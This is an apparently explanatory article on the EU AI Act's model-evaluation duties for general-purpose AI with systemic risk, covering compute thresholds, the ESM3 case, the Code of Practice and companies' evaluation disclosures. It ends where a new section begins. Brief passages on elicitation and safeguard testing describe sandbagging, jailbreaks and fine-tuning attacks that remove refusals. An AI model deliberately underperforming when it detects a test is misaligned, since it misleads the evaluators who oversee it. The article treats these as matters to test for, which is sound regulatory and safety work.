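# Proportionality of Model Evaluation Requirements for General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act

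## The evaluation duty and the models it covers

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that power ChatGPT or Claude, to test those models for risks that could spread across the EU and to reduce the risks they find. EU law also requires such obligations to be proportionate, which roughly means that a rule should burden those it binds no more than its purpose justifies. The Act does not specify how many tests companies must run or how thorough the tests must be.

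The evaluation duty was a late addition to the Act. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, it sorted AI by use, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. A model that thousands of products could build on had no obvious place in that scheme. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation for which Uuk writes, pointed out this gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The member states and then the European Parliament drafted separate rules for such models, and the negotiators agreed on a tiered version in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, providers of open-source models have fewer, and providers of models with "systemic risk"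 have additional duties, including the duty to evaluate them.

### Models and systems

A model is a trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers (the parameters, or weights) and the code to run it. A system is a product built around a model, with an interface, filters, and perhaps access to the web or other software. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a system to an aircraft and a model to a jet engine that could go into many aircraft, civilian or military. The Act regulates high-risk systems by what people use them for, such as credit scoring or education, but regulates models by what they can do, before anyone knows where they will be used.

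The line between models and systems is less clear in practice, since a model's danger depends partly on the tools and computing power around it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is a voluntary rulebook that fills in the Act's duties for model providers. Under its recitals, the duties apply only to models, but the assessment should also consider the system architecture, other software and computing resources, as far as a provider can reasonably foresee them. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) doubts that the Act's split works. Carey worries that the law recognises systemic risk in the model, while the harm comes about through a system that may escape serious oversight unless it falls into one of the listed high-risk uses.

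### Three definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market. The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

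"Significant generality" is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion but does not count as general-purpose, because it can do only one thing. A model that misses the criterion still counts if, exceptionally, it shows broad competence.

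Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the Commission expects the level to rise as the best models improve. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and well behind it two years later without having changed.

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build on the model and pass it on to their customers. An earlier European Commission Q&A described systemic risk as the risk of large-scale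 harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

Carey points out that the term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means that one bank's failure brings down others. The danger there lies inside the system, while the danger from AI models lies mostly in their interaction with the world, with possible harms ranging from weapons to the erosion of democracy. Carey concludes that "systemic risk" in the Act is more a stand-in for uncertainty about these models than a measurable category. That seems right as a description, and it also explains why the law needed a countable criterion to decide which models the evaluation duty covers.

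### How a model comes under the duty

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Compute depends on how many parameters a model has and how much data its developer trained it on, both of which tend to make the model more capable. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A model with one billion parameters trained on the same data uses about 10^23, the Commission's lower threshold for general-purpose models. "Cumulative" means that further training by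 the provider adds to the total.

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers allocate computing resources before a large training run starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute at that stage and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification must state the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute throughout the model's life.

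A provider can attach an argument that its model, although over the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the leading models despite the large amount of compute used to train it. The Commission wants evidence for this, such as benchmark results (scores on fixed sets of tasks) or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of those results. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

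A provider cannot escape the classification by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal of dangerous requests. In the Commission's view, the risk still exists and must be assessed, and the safeguards become part of how the provider later meets its duties. Contesting the classification does not suspend those duties. If the Commission rejects the provider's argument, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. If it accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider is notified of the decision, but the provider must return to the Commission if the facts change substantially.

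The Commission can also bring a model below the threshold under the evaluation duty by designating it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Carey's list of these criteria includes the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, and the model's autonomy. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

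A model below 10^25 FLOP still meets the condition in Article 51 if it matches the capabilities of the best models. But as the Commission reads the notification rule, only compute currently triggers the duty to notify. The separate trigger for companies that modify another company's model is also based on compute. An unusually efficient developer could therefore have a model with systemic risk and no clear point at which it had to notify the Commission.

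### Whether the threshold is in the right place

The 10^25 threshold remains in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, although the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had just amended other parts of the Act. The Commission does not need a new law to change the threshold. Article 51(3) requires it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

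The Commission has been under pressure to update the compute threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one. No draft delegated act appears to have followed.

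As training gets cheaper and the frontier advances, ordinary models come to exceed a fixed compute threshold, and their providers must then carry out evaluations intended for the most advanced models. Better algorithms also produce more capability per operation, so risky models can stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would ease the first problem but worsen the second.

Still, the case for a compute threshold is strong, and it rests on proportionality. Finding out directly which models are dangerous would require evaluating all of them, and the law is meant to confine that expense to a few. Using compute as a substitute avoids this, because developers know it before training begins and a small company can easily tell that it is far below 10^25. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities when defending its lower threshold of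 10^23, and the same is true of the higher one.

Carey argues that the Act gives up on proportionality, the central idea of risk-based regulation, because it grades systems into several tiers but sorts models into only two classes. This is a fair criticism of the classification threshold: a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes on the whole set of extra duties, while one at 0.9 × 10^25 normally takes on none. But having only two classes does not mean that every provider above the threshold must do the same amount of work. The Commission's guidelines call for measures "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", and the Code has various ways to scale the work down. These adjustments apply after classification and are set out in documents with less legal force than the Act.

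The two kinds of error also differ in who has a reason to report them. A provider whose harmless model falls above the threshold has a strong reason to object, but nobody has a comparable reason to report a dangerous model below it. Detecting such a model therefore depends on the Commission or its scientific panel.

### A model that falls through: ESM3

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale that handles proteins much as a language model handles text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for designing vaccines and treatments, but it might also be useful for designing biological weapons. Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step account of a biological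 attack, from intention to release, and judged that the model could plausibly make four of the steps easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They describe these judgements as subjective and not based on measurements, and they cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

Even if Qureshi and colleagues are right about the danger, the Act may not oblige ESM3's provider to evaluate the model for it. They put its compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The Commission can also designate models, and Annex XIII even mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But only a general-purpose model can be designated, and it is unclear whether ESM3 is one. Recital 98 suggests that it is, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters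 and large-scale training as general. Recital 99, however, gives text, audio, images and video as its typical examples. The Commission's criterion requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, which ESM3 does not do. Its list of out-of-scope models also includes one trained to model "physical systems". Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is not meaningfully regulated.

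The paper wrongly assigns 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is the one anyone can download. At six operations per parameter per token, training that version on the 771 billion tokens the paper reports would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version, which users can reach only through the company's own filtered service. The freely available model therefore probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which strengthens the paper's case.

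Designation is not ruled out quite as firmly as Qureshi and colleagues suggest. The guidelines are not binding, and they expressly allow for a model that fails the criterion but exceptionally has the necessary breadth. The Commission could decide at any time that designing, folding and annotating proteins are a "wide range of distinct tasks". That is the first of the paper's four remedies, and the quickest. The others are to revise the guidelines, to amend Article 51 so that designation no longer depends on generality, and to use other laws such as export controls. Qureshi and colleagues would combine the first two. The case shows that designation, the backup for models the threshold misses, reaches only models that have already passed a separate test of generality, and a specialised model can be dangerous without passing it.

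### What Article 55 requires

Once a model is in the class, Article 55(1) applies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines summarises point (a) as a duty to "perform model evaluation using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools". Model evaluation means testing what a model can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has. "Standardised protocols" suggests that a tester should follow a procedure others could repeat, not just try things out. "State-of-the-art" ties the duty to the best methods available, so a test suite that was good enough in 2025 may no longer be.

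The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model, for instance by trying to persuade it to answer requests it has refused. The provider must conduct and document this testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. This purpose limits the duty somewhat, so the provider need not test, for example, whether the model writes good marketing copy.

Point (b) is broader and requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. "Possible" means that the provider cannot wait for harm to occur. "At Union level" most naturally refers to harm on the scale of the EU rather than one customer's losses. "Sources" are the causes of a risk, such as a dangerous capability or a safeguard that is easy to remove. Evaluation under point (a) is one input to this assessment, alongside others such as incident data and forecasts.

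The risks in question may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use, so the duty covers the model's whole life. The Commission counts that life from the start of the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and includes everything the provider later does to the model. The provider has to assess the risks throughout, with more thorough work at intervals and before key decisions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that keeping a model in-house exempts them. The Commission regards a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU.

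Nowhere does Article 55(1) fix a quantity. It does not give a number of tests, or hours, or a budget.

### What all providers owe, and why open source is no exemption

The duties of ordinary providers are mostly paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. The technical documentation must cover the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, but this only requires the provider to record what it did. Article 53 does not require a provider to run adversarial tests on its model or look for systemic risks. Even the documentation requirement varies by model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page, the information must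 be provided "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, do not owe the first two items, because openness is thought to supply much of what the documentation would. The exemption covers only those documentation duties, so it does not affect Article 55, and Article 53(2) removes it for models with systemic risk. This makes sense, because publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect a model but does not show whether the model can help someone build a weapon. If anything, providers have more reason to test carefully before an open release, since they cannot call back weights that people have already downloaded.

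### The Code of Practice and the alternative to signing it

The Act does not specify how much evaluation is required, so the Code matters a great deal. Independent experts drafted it, with nearly a thousand stakeholders taking part, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters (Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security), only the last concerns systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but Samwald and colleagues wrote into its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A European harmonised standard, once one exists, would go further by giving providers who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

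Signatories get easier dealings with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. When supervising signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta has not signed.

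Declining to sign the Code does not reduce Meta's evaluation duty. Article 55 binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and those outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, these providers report their measures to the AI Office and explain how the measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to the model, because the AI Office knows less about what they are doing. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory can argue that less testing, or different testing, is enough, but it will probably have to make that argument from scratch.

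These rules apply in stages, set out on the European Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. For the first year, the AI Office offered cooperation and treated signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission interprets "the same model" broadly, a provider that keeps updating an old model without a new pre-training run also seems to keep the later deadline.

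### Proportionality

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law with three parts. A measure must be suitable, meaning it can help achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. And its burden must not be excessive compared with what it achieves, even if nothing milder would work. For a model evaluation, proportionality depends largely on whether a less burdensome test would reveal as much.

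The rules for AI models contain a narrower version of proportionality. Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, on codes of practice, requires the assessment and management of systemic risks to be proportionate to those risks. Recital (c) of the Code adds that the degree of scrutiny, particularly the detail of documentation and reporting, should match the systemic risk at the relevant point in the model's life, and that signatories need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

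Proportionality in recital (c) depends on risk, whereas under the general principle it also depends on burden. The two standards usually lead to the same result, but they differ when a small company has a dangerous model. The burden on that company is heavy, but its small staff does not make the model less risky. The Code makes some allowance for company size in a separate recital, which gives relief from certain reporting commitments as an example.

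Other recitals support more testing. One applies the precautionary principle to risks for which there is too little scientific evidence for a complete assessment. In recital (a), signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. This demanding condition in effect puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do less. How the recitals fit together is not settled. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), which introduced the first scholarly commentary on these provisions, the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions can reasonably be interpreted in more than one way. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret them authoritatively.

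## Full evaluation before a model is released

The Code's evaluation requirements are heaviest for a company with a new frontier model more capable than any it has sold before. Before placing the model on the EU market, the company must complete a "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" (hereafter "full assessment"). The Code's lighter regimes each omit part of this process.

The company first needs a written plan, called its Safety and Security Framework, for assessing risks and deciding which ones are acceptable. It must approve the plan within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a template for such a plan, based mainly on the Code. METR said it did not believe the template was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels, which suggests that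 a company can have a complete plan and still test badly.

### The four steps

The company begins by identifying risks. It starts from the kinds of harm named in the Act's definition of systemic risk and keeps the risks that fit the whole definition. Four risks go on the list whatever else the company finds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or contributes to an accident.
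- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on power grids.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It then analyses the risk, partly by evaluating the model. Next it decides whether the risks are acceptable, using capability tiers it defined in advance and a safety margin. If they are not, it adds safeguards or improves security, then repeats the process, starting with identifying the risks. It may release the model only when it has judged the risks acceptable.

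The company repeats the analysis for every risk on the list, so the first step largely determines how much work the later steps require. The four specified risks set a minimum for that work.

### Where model evaluation fits

Model evaluation is one of five elements in the analysis of a risk, such as the risk that a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon. The company gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and what rival models can already do. It evaluates the model. It models the risk by setting out the chain of events from a user's first question to the release of a pathogen. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate". Finally, it monitors the model after release. Before release, the only monitoring data available are on similar models.

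A test score by itself is therefore weak evidence of risk. A model's 60% score on a set of virology questions matters only if the answers would get an amateur past a real obstacle, and the risk model has to show that they would. The same reasoning helps with proportionality, because a test that doesn't bear on any step in the risk model costs money without helping the company assess the risk.

Measure 3.2 calls for evaluations that are at least state of the art and that suit both the model and the risk. They may examine the model's capabilities, tendencies, effects and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). Samwald and colleagues list methods that vary greatly in cost. Question sets and benchmarks run automatically. Red-teaming is a form of adversarial testing. A human uplift study gives some participants the model and others only ordinary resources, then compares how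 well they do at a task. In work with "model organisms", researchers train a model to have a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to learn how to detect it. Proxy evaluations replace classified material with harmless tasks that require similar skills.

The Code does not require a company to use all of these, but it does require some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of questions and look for unexpected behaviour. A company that runs only fixed benchmarks has not met Measure 3.2.

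### Rigour: validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Companies' published evaluations include examples of all three, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects many of them.

Internal validity means that a result is accurate under the conditions of the test. One common problem is contamination, in which a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory. When Meta tested its model Muse Spark on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it excluded the competitions from the training data and cut off internet access. The Code also mentions large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and close reading of what the model did.

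A test has external validity if its results are a fair guide to what happens outside the test. Written biology tests have weak external validity because much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work, some with language models (including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and some with only the internet. Google DeepMind drew on the trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, because it was unsure how well test scores reflect real-world risk.

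Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Google DeepMind measured skill at AI research with RE-Bench, a published set of seven tasks. It used METR's scaffold, the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps, almost unchanged. Another laboratory with access to the model could repeat this if it also left out the two tasks that need the internet. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included 20 problems from its own research that had each delayed senior staff for at least a day. These problems are probably closer to real AI research than RE-Bench is, but outsiders cannot rerun the test without OpenAI's internal files. So increasing external validity can reduce reproducibility. The Code partly addresses this, since a provider may demonstrate reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and methods.

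### Elicitation

A model can often do more than it does when simply asked a question. Users can improve its performance with techniques from careful prompting to external tools, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers who do not try these techniques will underestimate the model. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and sets two minimum levels.

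Testers must be at least as skilled at getting the model to perform tasks as the people who might misuse it in the scenario being tested, such as a criminal group with good programmers. They must also test the model in the way the company expects customers to use it. If customers will connect it to a web browser, for example, the testers must give it one too. The tests must also cover uses the company is only considering, and known uses of similar models unless the company can exclude them.

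Test results depend heavily on elicitation, including how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least one of 12 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts. Since an attacker can usually try again, the higher figure is often the relevant one. Several companies also test "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

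Giving a model more computation does not always improve its performance. In Google DeepMind's cyber tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse with Deep Think mode, which uses more computation per answer, than without it. A tester who assumed that the setting with the most computation was the strongest would have understated the risk. Meta ran some of its sensitive tests without external tools and candidly described the results as a lower bound. A lower bound is of little use for showing that a model is safe, because the model's actual ability could be higher.

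The Code also requires techniques that reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every risk domain. In two of them, staff also read transcripts for signs that the model had detected the test.

### Testing the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 covers safeguards, such as filters and trained refusals. The more a company's decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard. The company must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective.

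Muse Spark met Meta's own "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats when tested without safeguards. Meta released the model after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta has not signed the Code, but a signatory in that position would have to test its safeguards very thoroughly. Testers would try jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks, which use further training to remove the model's refusals. A model that could not help with such weapons even without safeguards would need far less of this testing. The full assessment therefore scales with the risk, and a company with a lower-risk model can do less without an exemption.

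### People, access and time

Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. Machine-learning engineers may run a virology test correctly but be unable to tell whether the model's protocol would work. A relevant PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' work in the field counts as a sign of competence.

The team needs adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes an input), its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Deeper access makes theft or leaks more likely, so the company has to secure the evaluations. The team also needs information, such as the system prompt and earlier results, and enough computing power and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower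 the scores. The company must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, who should get the same kind of support.

The Code also gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. A company could defend a shorter period for a test it has run many times, and should allow more for a new one. Teams can test for different risks in parallel, so evaluating four risks need not take sixteen weeks.

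Even so, a month is a long time for companies that release several models a year, which gives them an incentive to start testing before a model is finished. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety evaluations and described the changes in the model's documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same versions of their flagship models that they had tested. A company that changes a model after testing has to explain why the old results still apply.

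### What goes into the Model Report

The company sets out the whole assessment in a Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, how the company built it and its intended behavior. It justifies the decision to release the model and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also covers the safeguards and security measures, any available reports from outside evaluators, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim version without delay.

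The company must report all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks. It must also explain what the tasks were, how it ran and scored them, how it elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare with those of humans where such a comparison makes sense. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports from the time of Claude Opus 4, shows why these details are needed. Readers could not check the companies' conclusions because Anthropic had summarised one group of cyber tests by stating that the new model did generally better than its predecessor, and Google DeepMind had not disclosed the score at which it would start to worry.

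The Model Report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from choosing flattering examples. Five samples are enough to show a reader how a test works, but not that it was sound throughout. If a software fault spoiled a fifth of the runs, five random samples would miss it about one time in three. If it spoiled one run in twenty, they would miss it more than three times in four. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any result that determines whether a model is acceptable.

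### How good is good enough

The Code uses three terms for the quality of a method, each with different requirements for companies. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate the risks at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", whether through best practice, the state of the art or something even more innovative.

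Best practice depends on what providers accept, so the industry has some control over it. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that leading developers accept proper elicitation, consistent protocols across models, suitable controls and baselines, and rigorous analysis. A method can be state of the art before most companies adopt it. A randomised laboratory trial is a plausible example, whereas most companies that test for biological risk already use written questions.

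The definition of "appropriate" covers the first two parts of the proportionality principle, suitability and necessity, but not the third, excessive burden. A company can therefore argue that a test is unnecessary because a cheaper one would reveal as much, but it will find it harder to argue from this definition alone that a necessary test costs too much. For model evaluation and elicitation, however, the Code sets a higher standard, "at least state-of-the-art".

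The exception in recital (a), for a less advanced method that conclusively rules out the risk, makes sense for tests that a model is likely to fail only if it lacks the ability in question. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about viruses, even with its refusals removed and with good tools, it probably could not guide an amateur through making one, and an expensive uplift study would add nothing. But if the model answers every question correctly, the test has not ruled out the risk, and the company needs a harder one.

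The exception saves less work than it seems to. A low score is conclusive only if the testers elicited the model properly and it was not sandbagging, so even the quick test needs some laborious preparation. Biology tests of frontier models also seldom give clear negative results now. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had crossed the company's threshold for helping to produce known chemical and biological weapons, and it required strong protections. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute substantially to such threats. OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion about AI self-improvement, where it saw no plausible chance that GPT-5.5 would reach its "High" threshold, but it used four separate sets of tests to reach that conclusion.

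The exception's legal position is also somewhat awkward, because it appears only in a recital, which helps to interpret the Code's measures, while Measure 3.2 itself requires state-of-the-art evaluations without qualification. A company that relies on the exception would be wise to record exactly why the simpler test is conclusive. Companies with a cheaper method can make a different argument under recital (f). If they can demonstrate that the method is more efficient and achieves safety outcomes at least as good, it should count as an advance in the state of the art. That could reduce the cost of testing even for a dangerous model, where recital (a) does not help.

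### Standardised protocols without a standard

Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols", but no harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models appears to exist yet. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does not mention one. Signatories to the Code may be able to rely on international standards as far as these cover its provisions.

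For now, the nearest thing to a standardised protocol is a public benchmark with fixed tasks and scoring rules, but benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Anthropic reported that the latest models had saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one such set on a single attempt. Once every new model scores near the top, the scores no longer show which model is more capable or how far their abilities go. A standard that set out how to design, run and report a test would last longer than one that listed particular tests, which would become outdated, probably before it was finished.

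### How far providers meet the standard

Written commitments are the easiest thing to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

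The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 51%, so the industry could do much better using commitments that already exist. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of the open-ended testing in Measure 3.2. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

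Stelling and colleagues scored companies against a more general ideal, so these figures do not measure compliance with the Code. They acknowledge that written commitments may differ from practice, that they checked whether commitments existed, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic's score may also describe an older text, because the company released a substantially new version of its framework on 24 February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. SaferAI updated its online ratings again in July 2026.

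The Future of Life Institute examines what companies report having done. Reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, found that companies' practices fell short of emerging standards, including the Code. The institute has also compared companies' disclosures on elicitation with Appendix 3.2, first in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and again in the summer 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June.

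| Company | Elicitation methods disclosed, November 2025 | Elicitation methods disclosed, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extra computation or attempts, scaffolding, prompting, tools, helpful-only versions | Extra computation or attempts, scaffolding with tools, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI | Repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompting, custom training | Repeated attempts, scaffolding with tools, versions with fewer refusals, open-ended probing |
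| Google DeepMind | Repeated attempts, scaffolding, tools, prompting | Extra computation, scaffolding with tools, multi-turn prompting |
| Meta | None | Repeated attempts, scaffolding with tools, context management, versions with fewer refusals |
| xAI | None | Versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | None | None |
| Mistral | Not covered | None |

The number of companies disclosing any elicitation method rose from three of eight to five of nine. Meta made the largest change, and xAI disclosed only one technique. The Future of Life Institute rates how clearly companies explain their elicitation, so a company could rate well for clearly explaining a weak method.

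For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of evaluations for manipulation in the documents on GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark. Manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess, and OpenAI is a signatory. The index's statement that no company ran human uplift trials for the flagship models it covered is slightly too broad, because Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could change people's beliefs in a study with human participants and a comparison group without AI. In biology, however, the companies relied on earlier trials with older models or on none. Omitting uplift studies does not in itself breach the Code, since they are only one of the methods listed in Measure 3.2, but without them it is unclear whether a model with high scores on written tests would give an attacker real help.

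The index's expert reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for risk assessment and Mistral an F. They found no public evidence that Mistral had tested its Large 3 model for dangerous capabilities, although Mistral has signed the Code. This does not prove a breach, because it is unclear whether Large 3 counts as a model with systemic risk, and even if it does, Mistral may have given the AI Office a full Model Report without publishing it. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of these reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Outsiders can therefore see that the leading companies do much of the testing the Code describes, but only the AI Office has the documents to judge whether any of them does enough.

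## Lighter tests during training and after release

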